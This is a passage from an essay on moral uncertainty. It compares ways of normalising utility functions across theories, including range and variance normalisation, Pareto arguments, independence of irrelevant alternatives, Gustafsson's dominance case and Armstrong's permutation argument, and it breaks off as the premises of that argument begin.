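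Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, summarises the classic theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite: with more than two options, if a voting rule doesn't use chance and never rewards lying, either one voter always gets his favourite or some options can never win. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) states that even when voters report the strength of their preferences, a truthful, non-dictatorial and Pareto-efficient rule is possible only with two options.

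Armstrong's *in the pareto world liars prosper* gives a short proof for two players, assuming that the rule always reaches the Pareto boundary and treats symmetric situations symmetrically. Each pair below gives the value of an outcome to x and then to y, and lotteries are allowed.

- In one situation the outcomes are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), so the rule must choose (0.95, 0.95). Player y can claim that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to him.
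- In another the outcomes are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), so the rule must choose (0.55, 0.55). Player x can claim that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to her and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95.

After these lies, the two situations look identical, so the rule must choose the same point in both. If that point lies between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0), x gains by lying, because it really gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. If the rule chooses any other point on the apparent boundary, y gains by lying, because it really gets more than 0.95.

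*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that a player who knows everyone's preferences can force the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution to select any single outcome that both players prefer to disagreement. The player does this mainly by claiming that the other outcomes are worse for him than no deal.

If a randomly chosen person actually makes the decision, nobody gains by lying about their favourite option. But this wastes value, because an even lottery between leaflets and cash transfers is worth 15 on u and 5 on v, while disease control is worth 15 on u and 9 on v. The normalisation based on this lottery recovers the lost value, but under it people can sometimes gain by lying.

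Variance normalisation offers more limited protection against lying. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed it works when a player doesn't know the other functions, and the earlier argument about voting power suggests why. If all options look alike in advance, the chance that a player's report tips the decision from B to A is proportional to the reported gap between them, and the player's benefit from that change is the true gap. The expected benefit, summed over all pairs, is therefore proportional to the covariance between the reported and true values. Among reports with the same variance, the covariance is highest when the report is proportional to the truth. Under range normalisation, a player would do better to move every value above his average to the top of the scale and every value below it to the bottom.

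Resistance to strategic voting should count for little when the "voters" are one agent's hypotheses. Lederer gives three reasons to worry about strategic voting: it hides which options are really desirable, it undermines guarantees that assume honest votes, and it favours people with the resources to work out a good lie. None of these applies to an agent weighing her own hypotheses, which fits MacAskill and colleagues' verdict on strategic voting. Resistance to lying does matter if she relies on advocates of each theory for the numbers, because they may exaggerate. Otherwise, variance normalisation's resistance to lying gives her no reason to prefer it beyond the argument from voting power, which rests on the same assumptions of ignorance.

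## What the Pareto boundary settles and what it leaves open

An agent who is unsure of her own values can ignore strategic voting, but she still has to respect unanimity among her utility functions. One option *dominates* another if it is better on at least one of those functions and no worse on any of them, and she has no reason to choose an option when she could have one that dominates it. The options that nothing dominates make up the Pareto boundary. This requirement doesn't rule out any normalisation, because a weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated option. And once the agent can use lotteries, for every point on the boundary there are weights that would select it.

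### Options as points, weights as a slope

With two utility functions, we can plot each option as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its value on u and whose vertical coordinate is its value on v. In the four-option example, A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 4), C at (1, −16) and D at (0, 0). A dominates C, which is directly below it, and D, which is directly to its left. A lottery over two options is a point on the straight line between them, because its expected value on each function is a weighted average of the two options' values. For example, a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B has an expected value of 0.4 on u and 2.4 on v. If the agent can use lotteries, the Pareto boundary is the whole line from B to A.

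Suppose she gives u a weight of a and v a weight of b. Points with the same weighted sum, a·u + b·v, lie on a straight line with a slope of −a/b. Sliding this line up and to the right, without tilting it, raises the sum, so the last available point it touches is the best option. Since the boundary has a slope of −4, that point is A if the line is steeper, with a more than four times b, and B if it is shallower. If a is exactly four times b, then A, B and all the lotteries between them tie.

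Under a normalisation, a is p/s(u) and b is (1 − p)/s(v), so the slope is −p·r/(1 − p), where r is again s(v)/s(u). The slope therefore depends on both the credences and the ratio of the scales.

*A fungibility theorem*, a post that credits the result to Armstrong, gives the converse. If an agent can mix her policies by lottery, then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the functions for some set of non-negative weights. The proof can be pictured with two functions. Take any point P on the boundary. The points that are better than P on both functions fill the region above it and to its right, and none of them is available. Because lotteries are allowed, the set of available points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region of better points is convex too. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't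 overlap, and here the line has to pass through P. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region of better points. So it slopes downwards, or is horizontal or vertical, which makes it a line of equal weighted sums for some pair of non-negative weights. No available point lies beyond it, so P maximises that sum. With three functions the line becomes a plane, and the argument is otherwise the same.

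A horizontal or vertical line means that one function has a weight of zero. This is a problem because an agent that gave v no weight would be indifferent between A and the disaster C. But when the lotteries are over a finite list of options, there are always positive weights that select P.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that Pareto outcomes are the same as the outcomes of maximising some normalised sum, apart from how the agent resolves ties. Range normalisation and variance normalisation both pass the Pareto test, but so would a rule that chose the scales at random. One commenter on the fungibility post accepts that the theorem gives no guidance on the weights, except that they shouldn't be negative. The shape of the boundary may not help either. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, plots five options, four of them on the boundary, and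 finds nothing in the plot to suggest a scale.

An agent could instead pick a point on the boundary by another method, such as a bargaining solution, and calculate the weights from the slope there. Another commenter objects that this makes the weights redundant, since the agent must already know what to do before calculating them.

### A compromise that no weights select

The theorem depends on lotteries. Suppose the agent can choose only A, B or a compromise E, worth 0.4 on u and 1.6 on v. E is better than A on v and better than B on u, so neither dominates it. But E lies below the line between A and B, which is at 2.4 on v when u is 0.4. If u has w times the weight of v, then A scores w, B scores 4 and E scores 0.4w + 1.6. E beats A only if w is below about 2.67, and it beats B only if w is above 6. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so no normalisation can select E, whatever the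 agent's credences.

If she can toss a coin between A and B, this is no loss, because the toss is worth 0.5 on u and 2 on v and so dominates E. If she can't, or if she thinks it wrong to leave moral decisions to chance, E is on the boundary and the weighted sum still excludes it. With a disagreement point of (0, 0) and no lotteries, the Nash bargaining solution would choose E, because it is the only one of the three options that improves on that point on both functions. So for an agent without lotteries, maximising a weighted sum requires more than avoiding dominated options, and she needs some other reason to accept it.

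### Options nobody would choose

Although no normalisation selects a dominated option, dominated options can still affect which undominated one it selects. At 30% credence in u, all six individual rules choose A over B, because the highest of their thresholds is 28.6%. Now delete C and D. With only two options left, every measure of spread is proportional to the gap between them, which is 1 on u and 4 on v. So r is 4 under every rule, the threshold rises to 4/8, or 50%, and all six rules choose B. The boundary is the same line from B to A in both cases, and neither the agent's credences nor the values of A and B have changed. (Deleting C alone would have had the same effect.)

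Arrow called range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated alternatives can affect the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* defends the fix that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggested for Abdullah's grants, which is to measure each function's range over the Pareto boundary alone. The boundary consists of exactly those options that would be best for some choice of units, so an agent who doesn't know the right units can treat it as the list of options that might be best. It seems reasonable to let only those options set the scale. Using the boundary also lets a modeller leave out dominated options that are of no interest in themselves, whereas Dhillon and Mertens need a set of options wide enough to include each person's best and worst possible alternatives.

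*Quantifying Inefficiency* derives this rule from six axioms. One is a restricted version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that removing options doesn't change the differences in score between the rest, provided that each person's best option and worst *undominated* option remain as good as before. That proviso already gives the boundary a special role. Ordinary range normalisation satisfies the corresponding axiom in which each person's worst option overall replaces their worst undominated one. The derivation therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks that dominated options should help to set the scale.

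With two functions, u ranges over the boundary from its value at u's favourite option to its value at v's favourite, and likewise for v. The sizes of these ranges are the losses Lᵤ and Lᵥ from the random dictator rule, without the squared credences. In the four-option example they are 1 and 4, so the threshold is 50% with or without C and D.

The repair has a drawback, because whether an option is dominated depends on which theories the agent gives any credence. Suppose she gives a credence of one in a million to a third theory, which assigns 1 to C and 0 to everything else. Nothing dominates C any longer, so it joins the boundary. The range of v over the boundary rises from 4 to 20, which raises r and lowers the threshold from 50% to 16.7%. An agent with 30% credence in u therefore switches from B to A. The new theory adds almost nothing to any option's score and assigns A and B the same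 value, so it changes the decision only by putting C on the boundary. Ordinary range normalisation would have given u and v the same scales with or without the new theory.

People with broad moral uncertainty probably have a little credence in many strange theories, and almost any option will be best according to some theory. The Pareto boundary may then include nearly every option, so restricting the scale to it would make little difference. If they ignore theories below some level of credence, the scale can change abruptly whenever a theory crosses that level.

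Like the redundant options discussed earlier, a dominated option may matter when she faces a different menu. If only C and D were available, the 16-unit difference between them under v would matter. This problem disappears if her options are whole plans, because a plan covers both menus and C can be part of an undominated plan.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The wish to ignore C is a special case of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ranking of two options may depend only on how each theory compares those two. This principle conflicts with treating the theories symmetrically, as an example with just three options can show.

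| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the agent has equal credence in u and v. Under independence, she can consider only X and Z when comparing them. X is better on u, and Z is better on v. She can't compare the sizes of these gaps, because the units are arbitrary and she has no third option to measure them against. So if she treats the two theories symmetrically, X and Z must tie. Y and Z must tie for the same reason. But then X and Y also tie, although X is better than Y on both functions.

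The agent has to give up independence, symmetry, a consistent ranking or respect for unanimity. All six individual rules give up independence. Both u and v have the values 0, 1 and 2, so they get the same scale, and X scores 1.5, Z scores 1 and Y scores 0.5. The agent can break the tie between X and Z because Y reveals that the gap between them is the whole range of u but only half the range of v.

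The same conflict arises in bargaining theory. Nash's solution satisfies a form of independence, but *Rational Bargaining* (2026) finds that this form is incompatible with a set of axioms that includes symmetry and indifference to the choice of units. The paper adopts a weaker version, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy, and arrives at a form of relative utilitarianism.

Giving up independence is a smaller loss than it sounds, as the example of the five kindergarten children showed. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) illustrates a violation with two people and three alternatives. On a zero-one scale, the first person's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the second person's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first alternative beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second alternative rises to 1/2, the second alternative wins by 3/2 to 4/3,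 although each person still ranks the two as before. This violates independence, but it is hard to call it a mistake, because the first person's preference for the first alternative over the second has halved relative to her preference for the first over the third.

Dhillon and Mertens begin with a passage in which Arrow himself says that we must violate independence to learn from people's preferences alone how strongly they prefer one thing to another, because the evidence has to come from comparisons with other alternatives. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* reaches a similar conclusion by measurement, finding that in several settings, knowing what people think of other alternatives makes it easier to estimate which of two alternatives has the higher social welfare.

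Some other options must count, but which ones remains open. Peitler and Schlag split Arrow's principle into two requirements. The first is that preferences about unavailable options can't affect the ranking of the available ones. The second is that removing an option from the menu can't change the ranking of those that remain. They prove that no rule satisfies both requirements together with rationality, unanimity and equal treatment. Weakening the second leads to range normalisation over the menu, and weakening the first leads to range normalisation over every possible option. Choosing between narrow and broad normalisation therefore partly means choosing which requirement to weaken.

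They borrow an example from Sen to show that the second requirement can be too strict. A polite guest may decline the last apple in a bowl, yet take one when there are two. But this doesn't justify what happened when C and D were deleted. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and a theory of good manners would value them differently. Deleting C and D left the values of A and B unchanged on both functions and altered only the exchange rate between the functions.

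The weakened axioms don't give Arrow what he wanted either. They allow the agent to ignore D, because under each function some lottery over the other options has the same utility as D. They don't allow the agent to ignore C, because every lottery over A, B and D is better than C on v. Yet C is the option that reversed the decision, even though no weighted sum with positive weights would select it.

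### Good choices that make a bad plan

Because the weights can vary from one set of options to another, an agent can avoid dominated options in every decision without having a stable exchange rate between her theories. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* raised this against the post's claim that the theorem gives people a reason to maximise a single weighted sum. Someone who applies the Nash solution to each decision separately always reaches the boundary, but the implied weights keep changing. The reply was that an agent who also has credences about which decisions she will face can calculate the expected value of her whole policy under each theory, and that a policy with changing weights can be worse under every theory than another she could have followed.

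*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains why this is so when several parties cooperate. If the parties maximise differently weighted sums of the utility functions, they can move in opposite directions along the boundary so that each function gains more than it loses. The same applies to one agent who uses different exchange rates in different decisions.

Gustafsson turns this into an argument against narrow normalisation. His agent begins with a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 1/2 + e, where 0 < e < 1/4. What she learns also determines which choice she will face. In the table, each pair gives an option's value on T₁ and then on T₂.

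| What she learns | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|
| The argument favours T₁ (node a) | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| The argument favours T₂ (node b) | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

When there are two options, a narrow rule makes the gap between them the same size under both theories, so the agent follows whichever theory is likelier. She goes up at node a, where T₁ is likelier, and up again at node b, where T₂ is likelier.

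Before she reads the paper, we can work out what this plan is worth if T₁ is true. The chance that T₁ is true and she reaches node a is 1/2 × (1/2 + e). Dividing by her initial credence in T₁, which is 1/2, gives a probability of 1/2 + e that she reaches node a if T₁ is true. On T₁, the expected value of going up at both nodes is therefore

(1/2 + e)·5 + (1/2 − e)·1 = 3 + 4e

By symmetry, it is also 3 + 4e on T₂. Going down at both nodes is worth 4 on each theory, which is more than 3 + 4e because e is less than 1/4. The agent's plan is therefore dominated, even though her choice at each node is not. She can see this without comparing the two theories' units, because each comparison is within a single theory.

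Evidence for a theory is more likely to turn up if the theory is true, so the theory's expected values should use probabilities conditional on its being true. That is why the calculation here uses 1/2 + e, even though she thinks each node equally likely before reading the paper. Using 1/2 would make going up twice look even worse, at 3 on each theory, but as a general principle it would also rule out the ordinary weighted sum, even when the units are comparable. Suppose the evidence will raise her credence in one theory to 3/4. If it favours T₁, she must choose between (5, 1) and (2, 6), and if it favours T₂, between (1, 5) and (6, 2). The weighted sum selects the first option each time, by 4 to 3. With probabilities of 1/2, that plan would be worth 3 on each theory and the opposite plan 4, so it would seem to be dominated. With the conditional probabilities, it is worth 4 on each theory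 and the opposite plan 3, so it is not dominated.

The available choice also depends, oddly, on what is written on the paper. Gustafsson removes this dependence in a second case, where a separate coin toss decides whether the agent chooses between (7, 1) and (6, 6) or between (1, 7) and (6, 6). Following the likelier theory is then worth 5 + 3e on each theory, while always taking (6, 6) is worth 6, so the first plan is dominated whenever e is below 1/3.

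### Normalising over whole plans

The agent can avoid the trap by normalising over her plans before she reads the paper. If e is 0.1, her four plans have these expected values:

| Plan | T₁ | T₂ | Score with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up at a, up at b | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up at a, down at b | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Down at a, up at b | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Down at a, down at b | 4 | 4 | 4 |

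Both theories have the same four values, so all six rules give them the same scale, and the agent goes down at both nodes.

Normalising over plans also makes her choice at node a depend on options that are no longer open to her. Someone else with 60% credence in T₁ might face the same two options, (5, 1) and (4, 4), but never have been able to reach node b. Her only plans are to go up or to go down, so if she normalises over plans, she follows the likelier theory and goes up. The first agent goes down, even though the two have the same credences, theories and options and differ only in what might have happened earlier. Gustafsson holds that unreachable options should make no difference, and also sees no reason why the moment before the first agent read the paper should have special authority over what she does afterwards.

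He argues that any method that doesn't compare theories faces this dilemma. At node a, such a method can use only the facts that the theories disagree and that one is likelier. It would be hard to justify anything but following the likelier theory, and the same reasoning applies at node b. So the method either leads to the dominated plan or takes account of unavailable options.

A fixed exchange rate between the theories avoids both problems, even if the agent picks it arbitrarily. At a rate of one to one, going up at node a would gain 0.6 × 1 and lose 0.4 × 3, so she goes down, and likewise at node b. If she instead counts one unit of T₁ as five units of T₂, she goes up at node a, where the gain is 0.6 × 5 and the loss is 0.4 × 3. At node b she goes down, because going up would gain 0.6 and lose 0.4 × 3 × 5. This plan is worth 4.6 on T₁ and 2.8 on T₂. It strongly favours T₁, but no other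 plan dominates it.

The rate must stay fixed while her credences change, and a result about agents with several principals helps to explain why. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, only if the principals agree about the probabilities. If they disagree, the weights have to shift over time towards those whose beliefs fit the observations better. Gustafsson's two theories also give different probabilities, since with e at 0.1 the chance of reaching node a is 60% if T₁ is true and 40% if T₂ is. A Pareto-optimal plan must therefore multiply the weight of T₁ relative to T₂ by 60/40 at node a, and updating her credences already does this. Rescaling the theories as well would shift the weights again, which the evidence doesn't support.

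A broad normalisation based on the agent's fundamental prior also keeps its scale fixed, so it passes the dominance test. Gustafsson concedes that a fixed rate may be just as arbitrary, but thinks maximising expected value with one might still be the best approach available. His argument gives an agent a strong reason to stick to a single rate, but no reason to prefer one rate to another.

### Credences that vary with the option

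The discussion so far has assumed that a theory's credence does not depend on which option the agent is evaluating. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, drop this assumption and find that the agent may then reject an option that every theory prefers.

Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The right-hand room contains an unconscious patient, and the left-hand room contains insulin that could save many more people if the blockade continues. The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences and assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. It has 40% credence in a two-level utilitarianism, under which it would follow rules where they apply and calculate consequences where they don't. This theory assigns 4 to the left room and 3 to the right. Both theories rate the left room one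 unit higher.

The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the credence of any evaluation that depends on predicting consequences to a tenth, and then rescale the credences to add up to 1. For the left room, both evaluations depend on predictions, so the credences return to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the two-level theory relies on a simple rule about saving lives and keeps its full credence, which gives about 0.13 and 0.87. The scores are

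left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

and the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with a broad class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which women can have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, because more of them apply to the departments that are hardest to enter. They conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a defect, and that methods which ignore context are too limited.

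Their result doesn't contradict the weighted-sum theorem, because the robot isn't maximising a weighted sum with one set of weights. But the robot's decision depends on where each theory has its zero, which is arbitrary for a utility function. When credences are the same for every option, adding a constant to a function adds the same amount to every score. Here the credences differ between the rooms, so adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's values adds 1.8 to the left room's score and only about 0.4 to the right room's. The left room is then worth 4 and the right room 3 on both theories, so the left room wins, although neither theory's preferences have changed.

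Ordinary expected-value reasoning can also allow for bad predictions. If the robot can't tell whether the blockade will last, a utilitarian theory should already assign the left room a lower expected value, because the insulin may not be needed. If that makes the right room better on both theories, the robot can go right without overruling either.

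## Permutation cases, where the individual rules agree

The Pareto boundary doesn't determine how much of one utility function an agent should give up for a gain on another, but symmetry sometimes does. In Armstrong's first, easy case, the agent has 50% credence in each of two functions, u and v, and can pair up her options so that u assigns each option the same utility that v assigns its partner. Here X and Z are partners, and Y is its own partner.

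| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 4 |

If we plot the options with u on one axis and v on the other, swapping the axes leaves the plot unchanged. Only their names distinguish the two functions, so if the agent maximises a weighted sum, she has no reason to weight one more heavily than the other. Armstrong concludes that she should maximise u + v. She therefore chooses Y, which scores 6, over X and Z, which score 5 each.

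As Armstrong points out, this argument is fragile. If the agent has 49% credence in u and 51% in v, the credences distinguish the functions. Symmetry still implies that if she should choose Z here, she should choose X when the credences are reversed, but it doesn't settle whether she should choose Z. The weighted sum p·u + (1 − p)·v favours Y whenever her credence in u is between 1/3 and 2/3, while My Favourite Theory favours Z when that credence is 49% and X when it is 51%. Both methods treat u and v symmetrically, so symmetry gives no reason to prefer either one. Even at equal credences, the argument would no longer apply if the value v gives Y changed slightly, to 3.01, because swapping the axes would then change the plot.

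Social choice theory offers one way to extend the argument. Peitler and Schlag consider a menu on which each option is the best for one person and the worst for everyone else. With two people, there are two such options, E and F. The social ranking must not depend on who holds which preferences, so exchanging the two people's preferences can't change it. Exchanging the labels of E and F then restores the original situation. So if E ranks at least as high as F, F must also rank at least as high as E, and the two tie. The gap between best and worst must therefore count equally for both people.

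Peitler and Schlag then add options like E and F to an arbitrary menu, read off the equal weights, and remove those options. This gives range normalisation in every case, symmetric or not. But adding and removing options without changing the weights requires their strict axiom about irrelevant options, which the other five individual rules violate. Armstrong's extension covers fewer cases but doesn't need this axiom.

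### The same values in a different order

Armstrong noticed that two functions can take the same list of values even when the plot has no symmetry. A *permutation* of the options is a rearrangement that sends each option to exactly one option, possibly itself. Write ρ(A) for the option to which the permutation ρ sends A. Two functions u and v form a *permutation case* if there are a positive number k, a constant c and a permutation ρ such that, for every option A,

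u(A) = k·v(ρ(A)) + c

The symmetric case is a permutation case with two extra conditions, that applying ρ twice always leads back to the starting option and that the credences are equal. To check for a permutation case, the agent can put both functions on a zero-one scale, sort each function's values from lowest to highest, and see whether the two lists match.

In such a case, all six individual rules lead to the same choice. The proof uses the two properties that their scales share: each scale depends only on the list of values, and it satisfies s(k·v + c) = k·s(v). Since u and k·v + c have the same list of values, they have the same scale:

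s(u) = s(k·v + c) = k·s(v)

Dividing v by s(v) is therefore the same as dividing k·v by s(u). With credence p in u and q in v, the score of option A is

p·u(A)/s(u) + q·v(A)/s(v) = [p·u(A) + q·k·v(A)]/s(u)

The last division affects every option equally, so it can't change the ranking. The agent should maximise p·u + q·k·v whichever rule she uses and whatever her credences. With more than two functions, the same reasoning applies to each pair.

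Several earlier examples were permutation cases. The theories R, S and T, whose narrow verdicts formed a cycle, each had the values 0, 1 and 2. With only two options, any two non-constant functions also form a permutation case, as u and v did after C and D were deleted from the four-option example.

Conversely, if we consider every possible rule with those two properties, they all agree only in permutation cases. Suppose the sorted lists on the zero-one scale differ in, say, third place. Range normalisation gives the two functions equal scales, but a rule that used the range plus the gap between the lowest and third-lowest values would not, because that gap differs between them. A particular group of these rules may still agree in other cases. For example, four of the six gave the same scale to the top-heavy function t and the bottom-heavy function b, although no rearrangement, shift or positive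 rescaling turns one list into the other.

### An example with five options

In Armstrong's main example, both functions take the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 over five options. Here is one way to arrange them:

| Option | u | v | Where the permutation sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.5 | −1 | d |
| b | 3 | 2 | c |
| c | 2 | 3 | b |
| d | 0.5 | 3.5 | e |
| e | −1 | 0.5 | a |

For example, u gives 3.5 to a, and v gives 3.5 to d. The permutation swaps b with c and cycles the other three options. The plot has no mirror symmetry, because a is at (3.5, −1) and no option is at (−1, 3.5).

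Because the lists already match, k is 1 and the agent can add the functions as they stand. With credence p in u, the scores are

a: 4.5p − 1

b: 2 + p

c: 3 − p

d: 3.5 − 3p

Option e can't win because b, c and d all beat it on both functions. The agent chooses d when her credence in u is below 25%, c between 25% and 50%, b between 50% and 6/7 (about 85.7%), and a above that. At exactly 50%, b and c tie. The argument from mirror symmetry applies only at 50%, but the rules also agree at 49%, where the agent chooses c.

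Now suppose that someone gives the agent v in disguise, as 10v + 7. This function belongs to the same utility class, but its values for a to e are −3, 27, 37, 42 and 12. If she added it to u without rescaling, she would choose d until her credence in u reached 76.9%, c until 90.9% and b until 98.4%. Each individual rule removes the disguise:

| Rule | Scale of u | Scale of 10v + 7 |
|---|---|---|
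| Range | 4.5 | 45 |
| Mean-min | 2.6 | 26 |
| Mean-max | 1.9 | 19 |
| Mean difference | 1.84 | 18.4 |
| Variance | 1.66 | 16.6 |
| Median deviation | 1.4 | 14 |

The largest scale for u is more than three times the smallest, but only the ratio between the two columns matters, and it is always 10. Every rule therefore restores the original thresholds of 25%, 50% and 85.7%. This agreement does not show that the thresholds are right, since six rules with a shared fault would also agree.

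### Weights, menus and labels

So far, the options have had equal weight. If some count for more than others, matching the lists doesn't guarantee that the rules agree. Agreement is guaranteed if the permutation also sends every option to one with the same weight. In the example, this requires a, d and e to have the same weight, and b and c to have the same weight. The agent could give 30% each to a, d and e and 5% each to b and c, and the six rules would still agree.

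*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* assumes symmetric weights in its argument about distance from indifference, on the grounds that any good method should at least handle this simplest case. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also allows unequal weights, perhaps based on how complex each policy is. Suppose that a, which has a value of 3.5 on u and −1 on v, is the simplest policy and so has twice the weight of each of the others. The credence in u at which the agent switches from c to b stays at 50% under range normalisation, but falls to 48.2% under variance normalisation and 40.4% under mean-max, and rises to 57.4% under mean-min.

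Adding an exact copy of a as a full option has the same effect, because 3.5 then appears twice in u's list and −1 appears twice in v's.

A broad rule that measures each function menu by menu has a further condition, which applies to range normalisation too: the permutation must send each menu to an equally likely one. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face the menu a, b, c or the menu c, d, e. The range of u is 1.5 on the first menu and 3 on the second, averaging 2.25. The range of v is 4 on the first and 3 on the second, averaging 3.5. On the first menu, she should therefore switch from c to b at a credence in u of 39.1%. The permutation fails to match the functions here because it sends a, b and c to d, c and b, and she can't face that menu.

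The rule must also not depend on which option has which value. In a reply to a comment on the permutation post, Armstrong says that normalising each function individually, by any of the known methods, always gives equivalent results in these cases. This is true of the methods he had in mind, which all satisfy his symmetry axiom, but not of every rule that scales each function independently of the others.

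A comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* provides a counterexample by suggesting that a dollar be given the same value under every theory. Suppose c differs from e only in leaving the agent a dollar richer. The dollar is then worth 3 on u and 2.5 on v. If she divides each function by its value for the dollar, she switches from c to b at 54.5%. If d were instead the option that left her a dollar richer than e, the dollar would be worth 1.5 on u and 3 on v, and she would switch at 33.3%. The rule still scales each function using that function alone, but it uses the values of two particular options, and the permutation changes those values. Armstrong objected instead that the dollar rule uses only a function's local properties, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. The commenter later withdrew the suggestion for moral uncertainty after finding that a theory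 could lose weight as it received less money, and so end up with none.

Economists use a rule of this kind when they measure consumer surplus, which expresses each person's gains in money. Peitler and Schlag show that the result can depend on which good serves as the measure. Suppose one person values a unit of food as much as three units of money, and another values a unit of money as much as two units of food. We can give the first person one unit of food or the second person two units of money. The first gift is worth more when measured in money (3 against 2), but the second is worth more when measured in food (4 against 1).

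### When the lists don't quite match

Exact matches are probably rare among real moral theories, so it matters what happens when the lists differ. The table shows the credence in u at which the agent switches from c to b, first in the original example and then after each of three changes. The options have equal weights throughout, and the copy of a counts as a full option.

| Rule | Original | With a copy of a | Without e | v gives a −10 |
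|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 50% | 50% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Mean-min | 50% | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.0% |
| Variance | 50% | 48.2% | 39.6% | 24.8% |
| Mean difference | 50% | 47.4% | 40.8% | 28.0% |
| Median deviation | 50% | 45.9% | 42.1% | 30.4% |
| Mean-max | 50% | 40.4% | 43.5% | 33.9% |

In the last column, v's value for a falls from −1 to −10. This triples the range of v, from 4.5 to 13.5, and roughly triples its standard deviation, from 1.66 to 5.01. The mean-max gap only rises from 1.9 to 3.7, because lowering one of five values by 9 lowers the average by 1.8. Although the values of b and c are unchanged in both functions, an agent with 30% credence in u now chooses c under mean-max and median deviation, and b under the other four rules.

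Removing e also ends the agreement, even though e is dominated, because u's value of −1 for e matched v's value of −1 for a. Whether two functions form a permutation case can therefore depend on options that no sensible agent would choose. Anyone who thinks such options should not affect the scale will find the agreement less impressive.

Small differences in the values have little effect, because each scale changes continuously with them. If v's value for a falls only to −1.1, the switch from c to b happens between 49.2% and 49.7% under all six rules. So when two theories nearly match, an agent can often decide without choosing a rule, as long as her credences aren't close to a threshold.

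Near matches may be more common among people than among theories. A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* suggests that people's preferences tend to have a similar structure, except that each person's are centred on what happens to them. If Alice cares about her own health roughly as Bob cares about his, swapping their positions in every outcome approximately turns one utility function into the other. The commenter thinks this resemblance helps us judge when something matters more to one person than to another. A similar swap is harder to find between total utilitarianism and a theory that forbids lying, since the first assigns a huge variety of values and the second perhaps only two.

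### Collective rules can disagree even when the lists match

The agreement result doesn't cover collective rules, which can depend on how the values of u and v are paired. In the five-option example, a is the best option on u and d is the best on v. Choosing d instead of a lowers u by 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, while choosing a instead of d lowers v by 3.5 − (−1) = 4.5. These losses differ because d is mediocre on u, whereas a is the worst option on v.

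With equal credences, Armstrong's random dictator rule divides each function by half its loss, so it divides u by 1.5 and v by 2.25. Scaled to sum to 1, the resulting weights are 0.6 for u and 0.4 for v. Option b then scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, while c scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The agent chooses b, although the two options tie under every individual rule.

The other thresholds change as well.

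| Rule | From d to c | From c to b | From b to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six individual rules | 25% | 50% | 85.7% |
| Range over the Pareto boundary | 18.2% | 40% | 80% |
| Random dictator | 32.0% | 44.9% | 66.7% |

The middle row shows the effect of the unequal losses alone, because each function's range over the Pareto boundary equals its loss. The random dictator rule also squares the credences, which moves the first and last thresholds towards 50% and makes the agent less likely to compromise.

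Whether the Nash bargaining solution agrees with the individual rules at equal credences depends on its disagreement point. Setting that point at each function's worst value over all five options gives −1 for both, and the solution is an even lottery between b and c. Setting it at each function's worst value on the boundary gives 0.5 for u and −1 for v. The product of the gains is then 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 for b and 1.5 × 4 = 6 for c, and the agent chooses b outright.

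In the fully symmetric case, the two losses must be equal, because exchanging u and v leaves the plot unchanged. With the options X, Y and Z, both losses are 3, and at equal credences the random dictator rule chooses Y, as the individual rules do. But it switches from Y to X when the credence in u passes 58.6%, whereas the individual rules switch at 66.7%.

A defender of collective rules could say that the five-option case isn't symmetric, because choosing u's top option means a loss of 4.5 on v, while choosing v's top option means a loss of 3 on u. But comparing these losses makes sense only if the two functions already share a unit. If matching the lists has given them one, the weighted sum already includes the larger loss on v, and it is unclear why v should also be scaled down because of it.

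## The permutation argument, premise by premise

Agreement among six individual rules won't persuade someone who prefers a collective rule. Armstrong has a more direct argument for the matched scale, on which the two functions take the same list of values. He wants to turn uncertainty about values, which has no standard treatment, into uncertainty about consequences, which has one. His argument, from 2017, has four premises:

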